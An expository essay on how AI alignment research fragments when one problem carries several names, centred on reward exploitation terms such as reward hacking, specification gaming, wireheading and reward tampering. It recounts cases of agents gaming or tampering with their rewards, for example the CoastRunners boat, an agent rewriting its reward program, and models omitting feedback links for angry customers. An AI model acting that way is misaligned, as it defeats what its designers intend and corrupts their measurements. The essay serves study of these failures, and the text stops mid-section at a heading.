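# Literature fragmentation when one alignment phenomenon carries several names

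## What it means for one problem to carry several names

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and keep doing it as they grow more capable. The field is young, and its vocabulary grew quickly with little coordination. Researchers who notice the same failure in a trained system often describe it in different words and keep using those words in later papers. Different names in use at the same time for the same phenomenon are parallel names. They do little harm when readers know that they refer to the same thing. Otherwise, people who know only one name stop finding papers that use another. The papers on that phenomenon then form groups that rarely cite each other, which is called literature fragmentation.

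Two failures illustrate the problem well because each has several names. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In reward exploitation, a system earns a high score through a flaw in how its designers defined success.

### Reward, policy, proxy and out-of-distribution

Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner want clean floors. A small machine has no sensor for "clean", so they have it measure the amount of dust that enters its bin. That amount is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. During training the robot tries out movements, and after each one a program returns a number, called the reward, which is higher when more dust has gone in. Training shifts the robot's behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. The result is a policy, the rule (today usually a neural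 network) that determines what the robot does in each situation its sensors register.

Suppose the policy was trained in twenty flats with bare wooden floors. A house with deep carpets is then out-of-distribution, meaning its conditions differ from those in training. The policy may still work there, but its training gives no assurance that it will.

This robot can fail in both ways. If it tips out its bin and sweeps up the same dust again, the reward rises while the floor gets no cleaner, which is reward exploitation. Goal misgeneralization could occur if the dust in all twenty training flats lay under the dining table. Training might then produce a policy that heads for dining tables, and nobody would notice because in those flats it would also reach the dust. In a house where dust gathers by the front door, the robot would steer skilfully to the table and leave the hall dirty.

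The same terms apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Their reward may come from human ratings of their answers or from automatic tests of the code they write.

### Four relations between names and things

What a reader loses by knowing only one name depends on how that name relates to the others.

When two terms are exact synonyms, a person who knows only one of them misses papers that are fully relevant. Perfect examples are rare, but one that comes close appears in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites with much writing on AI risk. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes "Aimability" as a name for the task of building AI that does what its creator or user intends, whether or not the intention is good. The essay adds that people in the same community used to call this task the control problem. Many people simply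 call it alignment, which also has other meanings.

Overlapping names refer mostly to the same thing and differ in small ways. In *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), the psychologist Truman Kelley compared what schools called "achievement", measured by subject tests, with what they called "intelligence", measured by intelligence tests. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of one is the same in nature as the other. Any claim that a child's achievement differs from the child's intelligence can therefore rest only on the remaining tenth or less of each.

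One name may also have several meanings, and the best example is the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three of them by what a researcher wants to align, and with what. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want, and every shortfall in competence counts as misalignment. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. The third meaning, Takeover Avoidance, is the closest to the origin of the phrase "AI alignment", which they date to around 2016. Under this meaning, a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world, and the fear is that a very capable one could escape human control.

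These meanings can conflict. A recommender system that maximizes clicks may succeed at Task Reliability but fail at Social Judiciousness if it breeds addiction or polarization. Reducing a chatbot's factual errors looks like progress to people worried about misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may not welcome it without countermeasures, because it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. Jha and colleagues use such conflicts to answer the possible objection that one broad concept of alignment covers all three meanings. They argue that no single ideal can unite aims when a step towards one is a step away from another, though they concede that some projects, such as filtering training data, serve several aims at once. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not count keywords or citations because, they say, one has to know which meanings exist before counting them.

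Some rougher evidence also supports this. The Aimability essay mentions informal Twitter polls in which respondents split fairly evenly between "make AI do what we intend" and "give AI good goals" as the meaning of alignment. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read the abstracts of 281 papers on language technology and noted in their own words what AI was supposed to be aligned with in each. Their first pass produced 25 distinct labels, including "underspecified" for unclear abstracts. Because free-form labels can describe the same thing in different words, the 25 labels suggest that meanings vary but don't give a reliable count of them.

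In the remaining case, one name covers part of what another covers. Jha and colleagues place a narrower idea, Alignment as Fine-Tuning, within Task Reliability. Under this narrower idea, a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour matches what its users or developers want. They also place Thick, Socioaffective and Decolonial Alignment, three terms that other writers had introduced separately, under Social Judiciousness. They hesitate over Collective and Bidirectional Alignment, which seem to them arguably distinct. A reader who knows only the broad name misses special cases, and one who knows only the narrow name misses general results that may well apply to the narrower idea.

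### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists ran into these problems long ago and named the two mistakes that follow from them. The jingle fallacy means treating different things as one because they share a name. The jangle fallacy means treating one thing as two because it has two names that sound different. Kelley used both terms when comparing achievement with intelligence. He coined "jangle" himself and took "jingle" from Edward Thorndike's 1904 book on measurement. Thorndike had it from a Professor Aikins, though Wikipedia credits Thorndike. The example given for "jingle" was the phrase "college student", which covers part-time and full-time students, first-years and graduates, so that people come to treat a mixed group as one kind.

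Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) reprints a passage from a 1995 article in which the personality psychologist Jack Block argued that both fallacies waste scientific time. In his view, jingle suggests agreement where none exists. He wrote that jangle produces redundancy, partly because researchers ignorant of history reinvent old constructs under new labels.

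A literature can fragment even if no one commits the jangle fallacy of believing that two names for one problem refer to different problems. A researcher who has never encountered the second name has no false belief about it but still misses the papers that use it. The effect on the literature is the same as if the fallacy were widespread.

A reader trying to avoid the jangle fallacy can make the opposite and equally serious mistake of treating two names as synonyms when they refer to different phenomena. This false merge leaves one name for two things, which can lead later readers into the jingle fallacy. Kelley's discussion contains a useful test for whether to keep two names. He accepted that achievement and intelligence can differ in an individual, and that good tests occasionally reveal such a person when the gap is very wide. But he called sorting a whole school grade by the difference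 "a sheer absurdity", because the tests could not measure so small a difference reliably. By this standard, two names in alignment are worth keeping separate when the available experiments can sort ordinary cases between them.

### Where alignment researchers publish, and why they coin names

In an established science, a new term usually has to get past editors and referees, who can ask why the author did not use the existing one. Much alignment writing skips that stage and appears on forums such as LessWrong, on AI laboratories' blogs, and as preprints, which are papers posted on servers like arXiv before or instead of peer review. Some of it also appears at the large machine-learning conferences.

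In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety, the wider field to which most alignment work belongs, with AI ethics. For AI ethics they used the complete proceedings of two conferences, 1,775 papers in all. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its newest work often circulates as preprints and blog posts, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, reaching 1,780. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used real AI safety documents to build test scenarios for language models. These were 53 documents from the blog of the AI company Anthropic, 33 from the blog of the research group Redwood Research, 25 essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 24 podcast transcripts and a long forecast called *AI 2027*. The researchers chose them to produce vivid scenarios, not to survey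 the field, but the selection does show how much of the discussion takes place outside journals.

There is little direct evidence on why authors coin names. The publishing pattern suggests one reason, which is that nobody screens new terms before they reach readers. Another possible reason is that authors work in different research areas. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes alignment as a field that divides up and names its problems in various ways. It cites a survey by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters in the alignment literature, including one on agents that act in simulated or real environments, one on non-agentic systems such as language models, and one on theoretical foundations. A researcher who notices an odd behaviour will tend to describe it in the terms used in their own cluster.

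Distance between groups makes this worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two communities share venues but work on separate agendas, one can "rediscover" concepts that the other already has, without citing it. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and 95.4 per cent of papers fell into the category they call disengagement. That category presumably also includes narrow technical papers that had no reason to discuss the other field. The figure also describes two whole fields and does not measure the rediscovery they warn of.

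Authors also coin names on purpose, to avoid a word that has become too vague. The Aimability essay openly tries to do this, and it pairs its new term with "Goalcraft", for the choice of goals to give an AI. In the comments, one reader proposed a different pair, "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment. Jha and colleagues also recommend more specific terms, such as "Preference Alignment" for studies of whether a present-day model has desirable preferences. The advice is sensible, but every such term adds another name, so reducing jingle this way can increase jangle unless the author also records which older names cover the same ground.

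### How researchers find earlier work

A researcher who wants to know what others have already done has four main routes, and they depend on shared words to different degrees.

A keyword search returns documents that contain the searcher's term, so it misses relevant papers that use only another name for the same problem. Specialists in information retrieval call this failure vocabulary mismatch.

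A reader can follow a paper's references backwards, or find later papers that cite it, without knowing what name those papers use for the phenomenon. But these links exist only where an author made them, and that author may have found references by keyword. If the author's search term didn't match the name another paper uses, the citation may be missing, and the reader may not notice.

Meaning-based search uses software to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used such lists to track how similar safety and ethics papers were from year to year. A search tool that uses them can match a query to a paper that shares none of its words. It works less well when a name is so new or opaque that the software has had little text from which to place it.

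A researcher who doesn't know the term used in another literature can describe the behaviour to a colleague who has read that literature and ask for the name.

Outside alignment, Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, checked how they had found each of the 495 sources in one large review. The search they had planned in advance yielded 30 per cent, "snowballing" (mostly following up references) yielded 51 per cent, and personal knowledge or contacts yielded 24 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100, presumably because some sources came by more than one route. ReStore, an online collection of material on research methods, reproduces the underlying counts, which include 126 sources from electronic databases, 24 from searching journals by hand, 218 from reference lists and 34 from tracking later citations.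 Database search alone would have found about a quarter of the total. This was a single review of a complicated subject, and database searches miss papers for reasons other than vocabulary, but the figures show how much can depend on the routes that start from a paper or a person.

### The costs, and the evidence for them

When one problem has several names, a search may miss papers, which lowers its recall, the share of all relevant papers that it finds. A reader who follows references from one paper may never reach related work under another name. Researchers may overlook earlier work and present an old idea or result as new, or repeat experiments whose outcome someone has already reported. One of these failures can lead to another, since an author who misses a paper in a search cannot cite it, and later readers of that author then have no reference to follow.

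Few studies directly measure any of this within alignment. The closest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, which examines the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. Its network analysis uses co-authorship among 4,564 people with more than one paper, although Jha and colleagues cite it as a study of citation patterns that found each community keeping largely to itself. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy signal of intellectual contact. Their network therefore shows how much the two fields collaborate, but not whether researchers who use different names for one failure find each other's papers.

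Evidence on the four costs has to come from case histories within alignment and from measurements in fields with longer records. The case histories show which names arose, when, and who cited whom, and the measurements show how often searches and citations fail in general. In *Homophily and missing links in citation networks*, Ciotti, Bonaventura and colleagues (2015) found that the more similar two articles are, the more likely one is to cite the other. They used this regularity to estimate the proportion of citations missing between similar papers, by journal and by sub-field. The same calculation on alignment papers, grouped by the names they use, would measure literature fragmentation directly.

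## The names given to reward exploitation

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the point is to finish the race, but the agent was rewarded only for its score, which rises when a boat hits targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

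Researchers agree on what the boat did but use different names for it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) cites it as an example of "reward gaming". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with it as a case of "reward hacking". *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) lists it under "specification gaming". In other cases, some authors distinguish between these terms, but their distinctions conflict.

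### Wireheading

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats with a wire in the brain's reward centre would go to great lengths to press a lever that sent current down the wire. In later experiments, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), rats preferred this stimulation to food, to the point of starvation. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the word to an AI agent that takes a shortcut to its reward sensor instead of earning the reward. Discussion of the problem goes back to at least 2001, the date of the earliest work on it cited in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025).

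*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of learning agents, contains a small working example. The agent moves around a grid collecting rewards, but one tile lets it modify its own sensors. After that, it perceives every reward as about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle. Ordinary play earns far less, so an agent that maximizes perceived reward does best by heading for the tile.

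A related term is "self-delusion", from work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in 2011. They imagined an agent that uses a "delusion box" to distort its own perceptions so that it seems to be doing well.

### Reward hacking

Later papers usually credit the term "reward hacking" to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it is at least eleven years older. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) cites page 239 of a 2005 work by Hutter for the term, and seems to treat it as another name for wireheading.

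Amodei and colleagues made the term much broader. For them, reward hacking happens when a designer's written objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but defeats its purpose. They call this a generalization of wireheading. In their running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

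They list six ways in which this can come about:

- The agent sees the world only imperfectly, so the designers can reward only what it perceives.
- A complicated system has bugs, and some of them affect the reward.
- The reward depends on an abstract concept that a neural network had to learn, and some inputs fool the network.
- A measure that normally goes along with success stops doing so once the agent optimizes it hard.
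- The reward feeds on itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- The agent interferes with the physical sensor or circuit that computes the reward.

They call only the last of these wireheading. So within about a decade, "reward hacking" went from apparently meaning the same thing as wireheading to meaning a broader category that includes it.

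Amodei and colleagues also defended having such a broad term. They argued that the failures come from general causes, such as goals that the agent can only partly observe, and that research on those causes could help in many tasks at once. They were responding to the possible objection that the examples have little in common and that each designer should simply write a better objective. Their argument supports using one umbrella name but leaves open what to call the kinds of failure it covers.

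The 2017 paper on corrupted rewards added another umbrella name. According to a footnote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), reward hacking "has also been called reward corruption".

### Reward gaming and reward tampering

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested learning agents in very simple worlds of at most ten cells by ten. Each world has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. When the two differ, Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem. Reward gaming is one of four such problems, and for it they ask how to build agents that do not "introduce or exploit errors in the reward function".

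Two of the worlds illustrate this. In the boat race, a much-simplified CoastRunners, the agent gets reward for passing over arrow tiles in the right direction, and it can collect that reward in a loop without completing laps. In the tomato garden, the agent is supposed to water plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.

The boat finds an easy way to satisfy the scoring rule without changing it, whereas the gardener corrupts the information the rule uses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* put both under reward gaming, which the word "introduce" in its definition allows. A year later Leike, with several of the same co-authors, separated them in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. That paper uses reward hacking as the general term and divides it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecification in the reward function, and reward tampering, where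 it interferes with the process that computes the reward. It credits the term "reward tampering" to Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report that classifies the sources of misalignment in learning agents.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the 2017 worlds with language models as the agents. It still labels the boat race "reward gaming", but it now puts the tomato garden under "observation/reward tampering". Someone searching for experiments on tampering could easily miss the 2017 results on the garden, even though the basic trick is the same.

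The fullest treatment of the term is *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019). They describe the process that produces a reward as typically including a program that computes it, a way to feed that program information about the world, and perhaps a way for users to update the program. An agent tampers if it inappropriately influences any of these. One of their examples uses a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making the right sequence of moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. In a hypothetical example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own, and replaces its reward program with one that always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude gaming from tampering. By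 their definition, the CoastRunners boat didn't tamper, because the score counter worked as programmed.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. Reward function tampering alters the reward program or the feedback that trains it, and RF-input tampering alters the information that reaches it. They mention that people sometimes use "wireheading" for interference with the program or its output, and they treat the older delusion box as a problem of inputs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* instead describes wireheading as a subset of reward hacking specific to tampering with the observation channel, which is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms. The special tile in *AIXIjs*, which alters sensors, would also be input tampering. A reader who collects papers on wireheading will therefore find work on two different kinds of interference.

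One reason to distinguish gaming from tampering is that they may need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues that a more accurate reward can in principle prevent gaming, whereas tampering may call for more secure software and hardware. Skalse and colleagues doubt that the boundary is sharp. They point out that a reward function could penalize tampering like any other behaviour if the description of the world includes the effects of tampering.

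### Specification gaming

The usual citation for the term "specification gaming" is *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, an April 2020 DeepMind blog post by Victoria Krakovna and co-authors. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, summarizes the definition as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

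"Specification" is a broader word than "reward" because it also fits systems that have no reward in the technical sense, such as evolutionary programs that keep whatever design scores best. In one often-retold case, such a program was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time, but it instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The word also fits a language model following written instructions after training, which became important later.

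For agents that do have a reward, the term covers what other authors call reward hacking or reward gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand stories of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including one about agents trained to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The designers wanted the agents to win, but rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that slowly recover, so the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and attack them again.

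Some papers on reward hacking still cite work that uses this term. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), for example, cites the DeepMind post.

### Reward overoptimization and proxy gaming

Many chatbots learn from human feedback. People rate answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot then trains to write answers with high predicted ratings. Because the reward model only approximates people's ratings, too much training can make the answers worse even as their predicted ratings keep rising. Researchers call this reward overoptimization, or reward model over-optimization. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe it as a well-studied problem and cite work from 2023.

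"Overoptimization" is unusual among these names because it describes a matter of degree. As optimization against the reward model increases, true quality rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this shape a Goodhart curve and describes earlier work in which the slope was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data.

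A curve of this shape had already appeared in 2018, when researchers trained a reward model for Atari games, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces the graph as an example of gaming the reward model. Skalse and colleagues cite the same experiments and draw a curve of the same shape to illustrate reward hacking. A researcher who wants to find every measurement of this effect therefore needs at least four search terms.

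"Proxy gaming" is the most literal of the names, because the system does well on the proxy and badly on what the proxy stands for. The click-maximizing recommender described earlier is an example. The name's origin is harder to trace, but it has been used as a direct replacement for "reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists the preprint by Shihab and colleagues under another title, which begins "Detecting proxy gaming". The preprint itself uses a similar-sounding term, "proxy optimization", for one of its six categories of reward hacking.

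### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from economics and is much older than most of the AI terms. Charles Goodhart formulated it about monetary policy. As quoted in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. Skalse and colleagues date the law to 1975, while *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* dates it to 1984. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

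Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, a robot that uses more bleach probably cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use tracked cleanliness only while nobody was optimizing for bleach use.

Authors relate Goodhart's law to the other names in different ways. Amodei and colleagues list it as one of six sources of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues use it for the general observation that optimizing a proxy tends to end badly, which covers the whole family of reward exploitation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* calls the law and reward hacking "closely related" and treats the law as needing its own explanation.

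Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use "Goodhart" in a narrower sense. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would move from a "Goodhart regime", where it games the evaluation from within, to a "Campbell regime", where it degrades the evaluation system itself. "Campbell" refers to Campbell's law, a similar principle from social science about the corruption of social indicators. The two regimes are new names for something close to the 2018 distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering.

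### The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues

The 2022 paper offers what its authors describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Suppose an environment and a set Π of possible policies. There are two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. For any policy π, write J₁(π) for the return under R₁, meaning the total reward that the policy can expect to collect (with later rewards possibly counting for less), and J₂(π) for the return under R₂. The pair is hackable if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that

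J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is what the designers truly want, this means that some change of policy from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, so the true return is the number of rooms cleaned. One proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, and another rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

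| What the robot does | True return | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the return under the attic-only proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1. The proxy is therefore hackable.

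With the attic-and-bedroom proxy, the same switch leaves the proxy return at 1. No switch between fixed cleaning plans can raise this proxy return while lowering the true return. The true return equals the proxy return, plus 1 if the robot cleans the kitchen. If the true return falls, it falls by at least 1, and the kitchen can account for only 1 of that, so the proxy return can't have risen.

Even the better proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random, as in the last row. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Switching to the coin toss raises the proxy return to 0.5 and lowers the true return to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set contains every policy, including all random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant and so gives the agent no guidance. But for any finite set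 of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions exist.

The definition is deliberately strict, since one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would ever go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues justify this by noting that it is hard to predict which policies training will produce, and they admit that the strictness weakens their practical conclusion. An earlier experiment by Pan and others gives some idea of how often hacking occurs in practice. They built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

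The definition does not fully settle the vocabulary, because "hackable" describes a pair of reward functions, while terms such as reward gaming and reward tampering describe what an agent does. The mathematics can show that a proxy is open to exploitation, but not whether the resulting behaviour should count as gaming or tampering, or whether it still counts as reward hacking after training has stopped. Even the paper's title varies, with "reward hacking" in the preprint and "reward gaming" in the reference list of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

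### How papers of 2025 and 2026 relate the names

Recent authors who explain how these terms fit together give answers that can't all be right.

| Paper | How the names relate | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dharna and colleagues | Reward hacking and specification gaming are the same | "Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming" |
| Shihab and colleagues | The same at first, then specification gaming is one of six kinds of reward hacking | "also known as specification gaming"; later "satisfying literal reward specification while violating intent" |
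| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reward hacking happens in training, specification gaming in deployment | "exploit misspecified rewards during RL training"; "exploit flaws in its task specification during deployment" |
| Wang and Huang | Specification gaming is one form of reward hacking among several | "Sycophancy, length gaming, format manipulation, and specification gaming" |
| Parris | Two related concepts with separate origins | "The related concept of reward hacking" |
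| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* | Wireheading is a subset of reward hacking | "specific to tampering with the observation channel" |

Shihab and colleagues use "specification gaming" in two senses within a single subsection. They first give it as another name for reward hacking. A few lines later they list it as one of six types of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering, proxy optimization, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns and wireheading. An agent that rewrites its own reward is gaming its specification in the first sense, but belongs to a different category in the second.

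The paper's categories of specification gaming and proxy optimization overlap, which affects its measurements because each category has a separate automatic detector. The detector for specification gaming looks for unusual ratios between the proxy reward and the true reward, and the one for proxy optimization looks for a falling correlation between the two. An agent that starts to neglect the real goal could easily trigger both. The paper tests the detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, but the overlap makes separate counts for the two categories hard to interpret.

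*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* opens by saying that people sometimes call specification gaming reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues later distinguish the two by when the behaviour occurs, and they caution in a footnote that "reward hacking" has both a narrow meaning, limited to training, and a broad one that covers any exploitation of an evaluation.

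They have a good reason for the distinction. They tested finished models on tasks with a loophole. In one, a customer service assistant has to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it leaves the link out more often with angry customers than with satisfied ones. They then compared four pairs of models in which one model had received additional reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that this training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. Asking whether such training leads to loophole-seeking afterwards requires a way to refer to the two stages separately. "During training" and "during deployment" would do that without giving existing terms new meanings.

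The schemes disagree about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and Huang list it next to specification gaming as a separate form of reward hacking, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call it a form of specification gaming. A reader using Wang and Huang's scheme would not expect a paper on specification gaming to cover sycophancy.

Papers also disagree about how to classify the exploitation of bugs in a simulated world. Dharna and colleagues count it as reward hacking, along with the exploitation of badly chosen rewards, and say the line between the two is fuzzy. Shihab and colleagues put it under "exploitation patterns", which they separate from specification gaming.

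These papers don't show how common each usage is, and a larger sample could put one clearly ahead. They do show that a phrase such as "specification gaming rate" has no fixed meaning across papers.

### Why this family has so many names

Some researchers also call goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure", but reward exploitation has more names. Three explanations for the difference seem plausible, and some have better evidence than others.

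The origins of the less central terms support the idea that separate communities each coined their own. Goodhart's law came from monetary economics, Campbell's law from social science, and wireheading from brain research. Wang and Huang start from a 1991 economic theory in which employees put their effort into whatever their employer can measure. Dharna and colleagues add that researchers in evolutionary computation had long shared stories of reward exploitation informally before someone collected them.

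A small, overlapping group of researchers produced or popularized many of these names, and they knew the other names and often cited them. Tom Everitt co-wrote the 2016 paper on wireheading, the 2017 papers on corrupted rewards and on gridworlds, the 2018 papers that split gaming from tampering, and the 2019 paper on tampering. Krakovna co-wrote the gridworlds paper, the tampering paper, the post on specification gaming, and *AI Finds A Way*, which treats specification gaming and reward hacking as one thing. Everitt and colleagues have a paragraph contrasting reward tampering with reward hacking, reward corruption, specification gaming and wireheading. The group drew these distinctions on purpose, and much of the confusion came later, when other authors used the words without the distinctions.

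The shift from game-playing agents to language models is better documented, but it explains only some of the names. Most of the core names date from 2020 or earlier, so language models can't be the reason for them. Language models did bring overoptimization as a named problem of chatbot training, specific labels such as length gaming for answers padded to please the grader, and a practical need to separate training from use. A game-playing agent usually operates only in the environment where it earns its reward. A language model is used after training by people who give it their own instructions and tests, and there was no settled way to apply the old terms to that situation. The footnote by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues records the resulting split in meaning.

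Several papers tried to merge the terms, but none of their proposals became the standard. Amodei and colleagues offered an umbrella term in 2016, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* classed gaming and tampering under it in 2018, and Skalse and colleagues supplied a definition in 2022. The group behind the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization first presented them under the label "objective robustness" and later adopted the newer name for its own paper. Whether a similar step would have worked for reward exploitation is conjecture, but wireheading already had a literature with its own authors in 2016, and no single group could have renamed all of it.

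Age may also account for much of the difference. People were writing about wireheading in machines by 2001, two decades before the first experiments on goal misgeneralization, and each new wave of systems since 2001 has given authors another chance to choose a name. Counting the names in use each year for both families would test this explanation.

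## How several names make a literature search miss papers

A keyword search has four steps. The searcher chooses words, the search engine matches them against its index, the engine ranks the matches, and the searcher reads down the list until she stops. A second name for the same problem can make her miss papers at every step.

A student who wants to read all the research on reward exploitation may search for "reward hacking" because the people around her call it that. The search engine looks up each word in an index of the documents that contain it, so it misses a paper that uses only the name "specification gaming". If she knows both names and types them together, an engine that requires every word will return only the papers that use both. She has to join the names with OR to get the papers that use either.

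Many search engines rank matches with a formula such as BM25, which scores a document higher the more often it contains the query's words and gives more weight to rare words. A paper that mentions "reward hacking" once, in its related-work section, and uses "specification gaming" everywhere else matches her query but may appear several pages down. The student reads the first thirty results, finds most of them useful and stops. She cannot see from the list that another group of papers exists.

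### Recall and precision in a worked example

Two ratios describe how well a search has done:

recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers

precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers found

The student can estimate precision by reading what came back. She can't work out recall, because its denominator includes papers she has never seen.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 papers on reward exploitation. Of these, 50 use only the name "reward hacking", 20 use only "specification gaming", 10 use both, and 20 describe what the system did without using either name. Suppose also that each search returns some irrelevant papers, such as ones that mention reward hacking in a single sentence.

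| Search | Papers found | Relevant papers found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reward hacking" | 75 | 60 | 60% | 80% |
| Both names, both required | 10 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| Either name | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Either name, or "overoptimization" | 200 | 80 | 80% | 40% |

The first and third searches look equally good to the student because four in five results are relevant in each, but the first misses 20 papers that the third finds. Neither finds the last 20 papers, and adding more names to the search would not help because those papers contain no established name.

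Authors also use "overoptimization" for trading strategies tuned too closely to past prices and for web pages stuffed with search terms. In the example, adding the word brings in 100 more papers, none of them relevant, and halves the precision. If ten of the 20 relevant papers still missing had been studies of reward models that use only the term "overoptimization", recall would have risen to 90 per cent, with precision at 45 per cent. The student has to decide whether to add the word before she knows which case she is in, and finding out means reading through twice as many papers.

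### How often people choose different words

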